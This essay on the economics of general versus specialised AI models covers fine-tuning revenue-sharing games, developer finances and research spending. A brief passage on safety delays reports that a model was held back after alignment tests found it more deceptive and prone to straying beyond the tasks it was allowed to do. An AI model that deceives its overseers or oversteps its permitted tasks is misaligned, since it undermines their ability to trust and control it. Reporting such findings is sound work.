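Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, analyse this problem as a game between two companies. A generalist builds a general model, and a specialist adapts it to one field. They act in this order:

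1. They agree on δ, the share of revenue that the generalist will receive.
2. The generalist chooses how well the general model will perform, α₀, and pays for it.
3. The specialist chooses how far to improve it for its own field, to α₁, and pays for that.

The generalist and the specialist then sell the product and divide the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final performance. For example, if the general model reaches a performance of 21, the specialist raises it to 25, and the generalist's share is 80%, then the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5.

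Laufer and colleagues solve the game for costs that rise with the square of performance. If the generalist pays c₀α₀² and the specialist pays c₁(α₁ − α₀)², each keeps improving the product until the next improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. That gives

α₀ = δ/(2c₀) and α₁ − α₀ = (1 − δ)/(2c₁).

Suppose c₀ is 1/36 and c₁ is 1/72, so the specialist can make the same improvement at half the cost. The formulas then give these results.

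| Generalist's share | General model's performance | Final performance | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| 67% | 12 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 50% | 9 | 27 | 11.25 | 9 |
| 0% | 0 | 36 | 0 | 18 |

Even if the generalist could set the split itself, it would take only two-thirds of the revenue. If it took all of it, the specialist would have no reason to improve the product, and the generalist's profit would fall from 12 to 9. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets other companies develop iPhone apps and takes part of the revenue.

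If neither company can dictate the split, the result depends on how they bargain. Maximising the worse-off company's profit would give the generalist about 42%. Another standard solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the two profits and would give it about 38%. Laufer and colleagues find that these kinds of bargaining lead to sharing even when one company's costs are far higher.

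In this example, when the generalist's share falls from 67% to 50%, the product's final performance rises from 24 to 27, but the general model's performance falls from 12 to 9. Customers could be happier with their apps while the general model underneath got less investment. If the generalist could make improvements more cheaply than the specialist, giving it a larger share would improve both the product and the general model.

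The last row of the table is unrealistic because it assumes that a specialist starting with nothing could build an excellent product at the same cost per improvement as one starting with a good general model. This version of the game also leaves out Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's idea that a better general technology makes improving applications more worthwhile. Here, the specialist makes the same improvement whether the general model is good or bad.

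### Contributors, free-riders and abstainers

When there are many specialists, each can take one of three roles. A contributor improves the general model for its field, a free-rider sells it without improving it, and an abstainer doesn't use it. Laufer and colleagues show that two facts about the unimproved model are usually enough to predict a specialist's role: whether the specialist's share of revenue would cover the cost of selling the model as it is, and whether a small improvement would earn the specialist more than it costs.

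In symbols, these conditions are

r(α₀) > φ(α₀)/(1 − δ) and r′(α₀) > φ′(α₀)/(1 − δ),

where r is revenue, φ is the specialist's cost, and r′ and φ′ are the extra revenue and cost from a small improvement.

| Would selling the unimproved model be profitable? | Would a small improvement be profitable? | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Contributor |
| Yes | No | Free-rider |
| No | Yes | Contributor or abstainer |
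| No | No | Abstainer |

Suppose an app maker keeps 80% of its revenue, and its app would bring in 10 with the unimproved model. If launching the app costs 3, the maker will launch it, because it keeps 8. It will improve the model if earning one more unit of revenue that way costs 0.5, but not if it costs 0.9, because it keeps only 0.8 of that unit.

With a launch cost of 9, the app maker would lose 1 by selling the model as it is. Each unit of improvement that costs 0.5 would bring a net gain of 0.3, so four of them would make the app profitable. If the app maker could find only two or three, it would not launch the app.

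Nabla is a contributor, since it trained Whisper further on medical audio. An app that only adds a few buttons to somebody else's model is a free-rider. Nest's original thermostat would be an abstainer, because it needed no general model.

"Free-rider" is slightly misleading here because these companies still share their revenue with the generalist, and only abstainers pay nothing. A popular app that adds almost nothing to the model could provide more money for general AI than an excellent medical product with few customers.

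The conditions also limit how much a developer can charge. If the app maker in the example kept 25% of its revenue instead of 80%, it would receive only 2.5 from the unimproved model, less than the launch cost of 3. Each extra unit of revenue would cost it 0.5 and bring it only 0.25, so the app maker would leave the market and the developer would get nothing from it.

### Ten app makers and one better model

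Suppose a better general model would cost 25 to build and would raise the earnings of ten app makers from 10 to 14 each. The total gain would be 40, so the developer and the app makers together would be better off by 15. But the developer will build the model only if it expects to receive more than 25/40, or 62.5%, of the gain. If it expects to receive half, it won't build the model, because it would lose 5.

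More apps make the investment easier to justify. With 20 app makers, the total gain would be 80, and the developer would need only 31.25% of it. A developer that also sells its own assistant would need less from other companies. If the better model raised the assistant's earnings by 15, the developer would need only 10 more from the original ten app makers, or a quarter of their gain. ChatGPT's subscribers can therefore help pay for a model that focused apps also use.

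Competition between developers could prevent the investment. If a rival's model would raise each app maker's earnings to 13, no app maker would pay more than 1 extra for the model that raises them to 14. The developer could therefore collect at most 10 in total for its advantage, which is less than the cost of 25.

However, competition could force the developer to invest. Suppose it already earns a profit of 3 from each of its ten app makers and would lose them all to the rival if it didn't build the better model. It would then be worth spending 25 to keep a profit of 30, even if its revenue didn't rise.

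In the game, the companies agree on the split before anybody spends money. In practice, app makers can demand a lower price after the developer has spent the 25. The developer can't get that money back, so it may accept any price above the cost of running the model. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If the developer expects it, it may not build the model. An app maker faces a similar risk if it builds its product around one model, because the supplier can then raise the price.

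### Who pays for general models?

Anthropic's accounts are useful evidence because the company sells mainly to businesses, including some that build products on its models. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) also states that the company was profitable that quarter on an adjusted basis. The research firm Sacra reports that revenue was 1.72 times spending on computing and infrastructure, which implies spending of about $9.8 billion, not all of it on answering customers' requests. Anthropic's customers therefore paid enough to run its current models and leave money for other work, such as training new ones.

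Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times this spending in the previous quarter. The fall in this ratio could mean that customers had started to negotiate lower prices, but Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion, so it was not relying only on investors to pay its bills.

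Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from large customers. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, providing $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. They spent about $2.2 million each on average, compared with roughly $230 for each of some 40 million smaller customers. The large customers include companies that use Claude for their own staff's work, so these figures don't show how much came from app makers. But Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst, Rolfes, who sees customers moving Claude from isolated experiments into regular use through its API.

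Consumer apps probably contribute very little to model developers' funding. Sensor Tower estimates that all generative AI phone apps except ChatGPT earned about $600 million in the first quarter of 2026. Even if all of that had gone to model developers, it would have covered only about 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. The estimate leaves out web purchases, but these would have to be many times larger to change this conclusion.

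Consumers pay far more towards general models when they subscribe to general assistants than when they use focused apps. If all of OpenAI's roughly 50 million subscribers paid $20 a month, they would provide $12 billion a year. The true figure is lower because some have cheaper plans. For now, a moderate shift towards focused apps would affect developers of general models mainly through any cancelled subscriptions, and much less through what the apps paid for models.

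### Cheaper models and easy switching

Many business customers are trying to spend less. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes one who said that some open models (ones that anybody can download and run) were as good "without the price tag". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that some companies were looking at cheaper models or choosing more carefully which model to use for each task. For example, an app maker might send simple requests to a small model and only difficult ones to an expensive model.

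Customers can also leave fairly easily. Rolfes told Morningstar that Anthropic's revenue is repeatable but not necessarily contractual, so many customers may be free to leave when something better appears. The falls in revenue share on OpenRouter after rival releases suggest that some do switch. Easy switching lets app makers keep more of the gain from each better model, leaving less for the developer that built it. It also means that a developer that stops improving its models risks losing customers.

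Lower spending per task doesn't necessarily reduce developers' revenue. If an app maker cuts the cost of each task by 80% but its customers then run ten times as many tasks, it pays twice as much as before. Rolfes says that customers were using more AI agents for more steps and that, on each task, consumers were using more tokens, which developers charge for.

Anthropic's sales grew quickly despite customers' complaints about cost. In early June, Axios reported that the company was on track for nearly $50 billion in annual revenue. By the end of October, its annual rate had reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, so the pressure on prices may have had some effect.

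### Cursor and its suppliers

Cursor, an AI code editor, shows how far a successful app maker can reduce its dependence on model developers. TMTPost's *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* reports that Cursor reached annual revenue of several billion dollars within three years and had roughly a million paying users. Cursor also trained its own models, which lowered its costs and improved its profit margins. TMTPost still concludes that Cursor remained under the control of the big model developers, even at a valuation of $60 billion.

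A company that supplies AI models can also compete with its customers. Anthropic sells models to coding companies and has its own coding product, Claude Code. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some business customers moved to Claude Code when Cursor raised its prices in 2026. These customers still use a focused product, but Anthropic now receives their whole payment instead of a share. This should increase the money available for general models.

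Other companies avoided both products by using open-source harnesses, free software that connects a model to a programmer's files and tools. Constantin reports savings of up to 97%, though the usual saving is presumably smaller. If savings that large became common without a large increase in use, developers of expensive models would lose a lot of revenue from coding.

Cursor has also tried to get more from the models it uses. It had teams of AI agents write SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch, and compared different mixes of models. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. This resembles Drexler's picture of many components working together, and it shows how an app maker can replace some of its spending on models with its own engineering.

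An app maker that trains its own models can still depend on general ones. In March 2026, Cursor acknowledged that its Composer 2 model had started from Kimi K2.5, an open general model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor then trained it further for programming. Cursor needed somebody else to build a capable general model first, just as Nabla needed Whisper.

But a company that starts from an open model may pay the model's developer little or nothing. This is probably the most likely way for specialised products to reduce investment in general models while still depending on them. Suppose three of the ten app makers in the earlier example switched to specialised versions of an open model and no longer benefited from the new model. The remaining gain would be 28, and the new model's developer would need more than 89% of it to justify spending 25. If four switched, the gain would be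 24, so even all of it would not cover the developer's spending.

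## Have AI developers turned away from general capability?

A developer turning away from general capability would give general research a smaller share of its computing power and staff. Its general models would probably improve more slowly, and it might eventually stop building them. New focused products are much weaker evidence of such a shift, since they can still run on general models.

### From "creating gods" to building products

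In 2024, AI developers seemed to be starting to turn away from general capability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* that OpenAI and Anthropic had built models without thinking much about products, while Google and Microsoft had rushed AI into everything they sold. OpenAI, for example, took about six months to release a ChatGPT app for the iPhone. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers had wrongly assumed that because their models were general, they didn't need to find out what people wanted. They saw OpenAI changing from a research lab into something like an ordinary product company, and welcomed the change.

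They listed five obstacles to consumer AI: cost, reliability, privacy, security and the user interface. They doubted that the methods that got a model to 90% reliability would get it to 100%, and an AI travel agent that books the right destination only 90% of the time would fail, because people expect software to work every time. This seems to favour work on products over models, but they also noted that a cheaper model can attempt a task many times. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, and software can recognise a success, the chance that at least one of three attempts works is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. Developers therefore have another reason to improve their general models, since doing so can help fix some of the faults that put consumers off.

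Narayanan and Kapoor were right that developers would take products more seriously. In 2026, Willison thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had finally found product-market fit, though his evidence was heavy use by companies' employees rather than by consumers. But developers also kept working on general models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, soon after Narayanan and Kapoor's article appeared, and more than doubled its research spending the next year.

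### OpenAI cuts its list of products

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because Google's Gemini had overtaken its models in some areas. He postponed advertising and AI agents for shopping and health so staff could improve ChatGPT. 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026) reports that he asked the whole company to focus on the chatbot, and that OpenAI soon shelved several expensive side projects.

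This is probably the clearest case of competition for consumers changing what OpenAI's staff worked on, and it favoured a general assistant over focused products. It may still have slowed research, because people making ChatGPT faster or friendlier aren't making the next model more capable. That would slow progress in general capability without being a move towards narrow AI.

In the same month, Altman told a group of editors that selling to businesses would be a priority for 2026. *Enterprise Will Be a Top OpenAI Priority In 2026* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reports that Altman described this goal as a problem of applications, not training. OpenAI apparently thought its general models were already good enough for many businesses and that it needed better products around them.

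Altman addressed specialisation more directly in January 2026, when a software executive asked him why GPT-5 seemed so much better at coding than at writing. Wallstreetcn's *"We really messed up"! Ultraman rarely live-streams "reflection"* (2026) includes a translated transcript, which renders Altman's name as "Ultraman". Altman admitted that OpenAI had got the writing wrong. For GPT-5.2, it had deliberately put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and with limited resources it had neglected other abilities.

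A developer can evidently specialize in part without giving up on general models. Altman promised to correct the imbalance, and he expected the future to belong mainly to good general models. One of his reasons was that even a coding model needs to write well, because apps contain text and programmers have to understand the model's replies. He also thought intelligence transfers well enough between tasks for one model to be good at all of them. Users' complaints about the models' writing had pushed OpenAI towards more breadth, the opposite of what the direction claim predicts.

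OpenAI closed its video product Sora in the first half of 2026. According to gentic.news, which collects reports about AI, OpenAI did this to free computing power for "Spud", the general model that became GPT-5.5, even though the closure cost it a $1 billion investment from Disney. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) links the closure to the cost of running AI and a tighter focus on products for developers and businesses. Few Sora users had kept using the app, so weak consumer demand for a focused product may have helped move resources into a general one.

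Closing Sora narrowed OpenAI's research in one respect. OpenAI had presented Sora as a step towards models that simulate the physical world, which could be useful for much more than making videos. Closing Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, mattered less because Atlas ran on OpenAI's general models and its closure didn't end any line of model research.

OpenAI has also merged ChatGPT with Codex, its coding agent. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Declares Chat Dead in Shift to Super App* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, OpenAI's plan in June was to add coding tools and agents to ChatGPT and use the free chatbot to introduce people to products that earn more. Thibault Sottiaux, who had run Codex and now oversaw all the core products, said the goal was a personal agent that could help with everything in a person's life. In September, Anthropic similarly began merging Claude's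 chat with Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

OpenAI merged its products mainly to win business customers and raise revenue before selling shares to the public. But if the product claim were right, one would expect separate products for separate jobs, and both companies chose to combine theirs.

### Research and the cost of serving users

OpenAI doesn't regularly publish how it divides its computing power. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to answering users. The best guide for 2025 is a set of leaked accounts that TechSpot describes, though they cover all costs, not just computing.

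| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Research and development | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Cost of revenue, mainly running the models | $2.7 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Research and development as a share of operating costs | 63% | 56% |

The last row, calculated from revenue and operating losses, is the best evidence in these accounts of a turn away from general capability. Research made up a smaller share of OpenAI's costs in 2025, mostly because spending on sales and marketing grew fivefold. This fits well with Narayanan and Kapoor's description of a company becoming more commercial. But research spending still grew by $11.4 billion, and it exceeded the company's revenue in both years.

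Research made up 75% of OpenAI's combined spending on research and running its models in 2024, and 72% in 2025. The share fell surprisingly little, given that OpenAI had to serve far more users by the end of that period. Part of the cost of serving free users might appear under marketing. Even if all $5.7 billion of marketing had gone on that, serving users would have cost $13.2 billion, well below the research figure.

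Payments to Microsoft made up $10.6 billion of OpenAI's research and development budget, which gives a rough idea of how much was spent on computing. These payments exceeded OpenAI's entire cost of revenue. The accounts don't separate general research from work on particular products, and some of the money presumably paid for Sora, but Sora is very unlikely to account for most of the increase.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

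In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models had learned to predict text during pre-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers create particular abilities mostly by using the intelligence a model gains in pre-training. If he is right, a developer that wants a better coding or tax product has a strong reason to keep improving the general model first. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, so the post is also good evidence of what the company's research leaders believe.

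The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next word. The tester takes the probability it gave to "chocolate", finds the negative natural logarithm, and averages this over many words:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

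where *N* is the number of words or parts of words and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the correct one. A lower loss is better. The typical probability of the correct answer is e^(−*L*), which makes the figures easier to interpret. The losses below are OpenAI's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct answer |
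|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

OpenAI expects further large changes in its models' abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which would correspond to a typical probability of roughly 50%.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used these data to calculate how fast the loss had fallen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4 to a loss of 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate and would take less than one at the later rate.

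OpenAI's models improved a lot in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, mainly through training that came after pre-training. The loss hardly changed over that period, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), so these years could be mistaken for a turn away from general capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

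In *gw's Shortform*, the anonymous forum user gw (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the sudden improvement in 2026. OpenAI may have failed for two years to make larger pre-training runs work, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the current pace may not last. It would also mean that OpenAI kept trying to build a stronger general base model through two disappointing years, even though ChatGPT was already growing quickly with its existing models.

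There are several reasons to be careful with the figures. OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of its own code, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is partly due to how the loss was measured. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the scores. The most important problem with using the figures to judge whether developers are still pursuing general capability is that the test contains only code. A developer could lower this loss by putting more code into its training data, without making the model any better at recipes or tax questions.

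Other evidence suggests broader gains. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December and 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. That is about 1.2 points a month both before and after the code red, so if OpenAI's concentration on ChatGPT slowed its research, the slowdown isn't visible in this index.

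The gains have been uneven. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on conditions like these. Models may therefore be improving fastest at whatever developers choose to train them on, much of which is currently coding. This mild specialisation could continue even while every leading model remains general.

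### Inflection, Character.AI and others that stopped

Some companies stopped trying to build leading general models. Inflection released a friendly chatbot called Pi in 2023 and raised $1.3 billion that year, largely to pay for computing. In March 2024, two of its three founders and most of its staff moved to Microsoft, which paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. Later that year, its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch that it would no longer compete to make the most advanced models.

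Pi had about a million daily users, but it was free, and Inflection struggled to earn enough from them to pay for its next model. Pi was also a fairly general assistant. Its users weren't asking for a narrow product, and many of those who left probably went to ChatGPT.

Character.AI is a better case for the direction claim because it had a popular focused product. Former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company, which trained its own models for conversations with artificial characters. In August 2024, both founders returned to Google with part of the research team in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept the app and began to rely more on other companies' models. Dominic Perella, then its interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that training leading models had become too expensive even for a well-funded start-up.

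Consumer demand may have contributed indirectly to developers turning away from general capability. Suppose a leading model costs $500 million a year to develop. A companion app with a million subscribers at $10 a month earns $120 million a year, less than a quarter of that cost. A general assistant with 50 million subscribers at $20 a month earns $12 billion, so the same model would take only about 4% of its revenue. A company with a modest focused product therefore has good reason to stop building general models, even though one with a huge general assistant has good reason to continue.

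That reduces the number of developers but not necessarily the total effort. The people who left these two companies mostly kept working on general AI, with much larger budgets. Shazeer became one of Gemini's technical leaders, and Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's former chief executive, set up a "superintelligence" team at Microsoft in 2025.

Adept, a start-up that built AI agents for office work, gave much the same explanation when several of its founders left for Amazon in June 2024. It said continuing to pursue both general intelligence and a business product would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. The German developer Aleph Alpha also shifted its focus that year from building large models to helping companies and governments use AI, because its founder no longer thought a European language model was enough of a business.

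New companies also entered the field, including Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024. He announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued the company at about $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a company can raise a great deal of money for general AI without any customers.

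### Business customers and investors

Developers have reasons to pursue general capability that don't depend on what households want, most obviously demand from businesses. Sacra reports that usage-based charges provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21%. An agent that works for hours on a company's code uses the model far more than one that answers a question, so Anthropic earns more as its models become capable of longer jobs.

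Companies also often use both OpenAI and Anthropic models, and after each release they move work to whichever model is better for the task. This competition rewards strong models, but not necessarily ones that improve equally at everything. If businesses pay mainly for coding, a developer has less commercial reason to improve its model's writing.

Investors have paid for much of OpenAI's research. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. It then raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, or about 65 times its 2025 revenue. That valuation depends heavily on future products, and many investors may expect those products to come from general AI.

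This could change once developers have public shareholders. OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Shareholders who wanted profits sooner could ask for less research or for fewer unprofitable side products. OpenAI's cuts so far have mostly been to side products.

### What the founders want

Ordinary shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to turn away from general capability. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned share sale, describes a special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust can choose a majority of the board. The company's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, with no mention of consumers.

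A company can easily state a purpose, and it can interpret one as broad as this in many ways. The voting rights are stronger evidence, since the founders could keep spending on general models even if most other shareholders preferred a cheaper business. The founders' aims could therefore explain what Anthropic does, regardless of what consumers buy.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI developers also use their own models. If a developer spent $19 billion a year on research and a better model made that research 10% more productive, the model would be worth roughly $1.9 billion a year to the developer, even without revenue from customers. It could then use the faster research to build the next model, which may speed up research again.

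Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the core of its business is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals without this. A developer that believed this would expect to fall further behind each year if it gave up general capability to make popular consumer apps.

There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR studied Anthropic's research from the inside in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that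 publicly available models are improving quickly in the abilities this research requires.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the estimate for Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. In its own filing, Anthropic is more cautious than METR and states that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

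This motive gives developers more reason to improve coding and scientific reasoning than everyday help. In principle, a developer could build a specialised AI researcher and leave everyday tasks to other companies. OpenAI took a small step in that direction by emphasising reasoning and coding in GPT-5.2. However, if Pachocki is right that particular abilities mostly depend on broad pre-training, even a specialised AI researcher would have to be built on a strong general model.

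### Delays for safety

Developers have also held back general models, but the recent delays don't support the claim that they are turning away from general capability. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, attributed this to alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. The delay was over this one model's behaviour, and OpenAI didn't replace the model with narrower ones. It released a later general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

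A longer slowdown is possible. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal that developers adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and that each developer wait at a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes has its own alignment problems.

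Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores rose over time about 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on loss could cut the pace of progress by about half. An observer who saw only the slowdown might attribute it to consumers' preference for focused apps rather than to the safety agreement that caused it.

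### What if consumers had wanted something else?

General assistants were the most popular AI products during this period. Developers who kept improving general models would have spent money in much the same way whether they were following consumer demand, ignoring it, or responding mainly to businesses and investors.

A large increase in research spending doesn't rule out an effect from demand for focused products. Suppose this demand reduced OpenAI's research spending in 2025 to $19 billion, from the $25 billion it would otherwise have been. The accounts would still show spending more than doubling. It is equally possible that focused products attracted customers and investors and raised what would have been $15 billion to $19 billion. Nobody can tell from the accounts alone which is closer to the truth.

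The December 2025 code red shows that OpenAI reacts quickly when it fears losing consumers, but it was a response to Gemini, another general assistant. It is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the same people left for a tax app, a photo editor and a tutoring app. OpenAI might build those products itself on its existing models, as it has done with coding, or it might decide that a stronger assistant was the best way to win the customers back and spend more on general research.

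OpenAI has far more consumers than Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses, yet both have kept improving general models, and each has merged focused tools into a general product. This suggests that a developer doesn't need a large consumer business to pursue general capability, but it doesn't show how a company that has one would respond to losing it.

Researchers could learn more from a period in which many consumers cancelled their subscriptions to general assistants and switched to focused apps that ran on free, open models. They could then compare the research budgets of developers that had depended on those subscribers with those of developers that sold mainly to businesses. This comparison would also require knowing how much of each budget went to general models, a figure that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic currently discloses.
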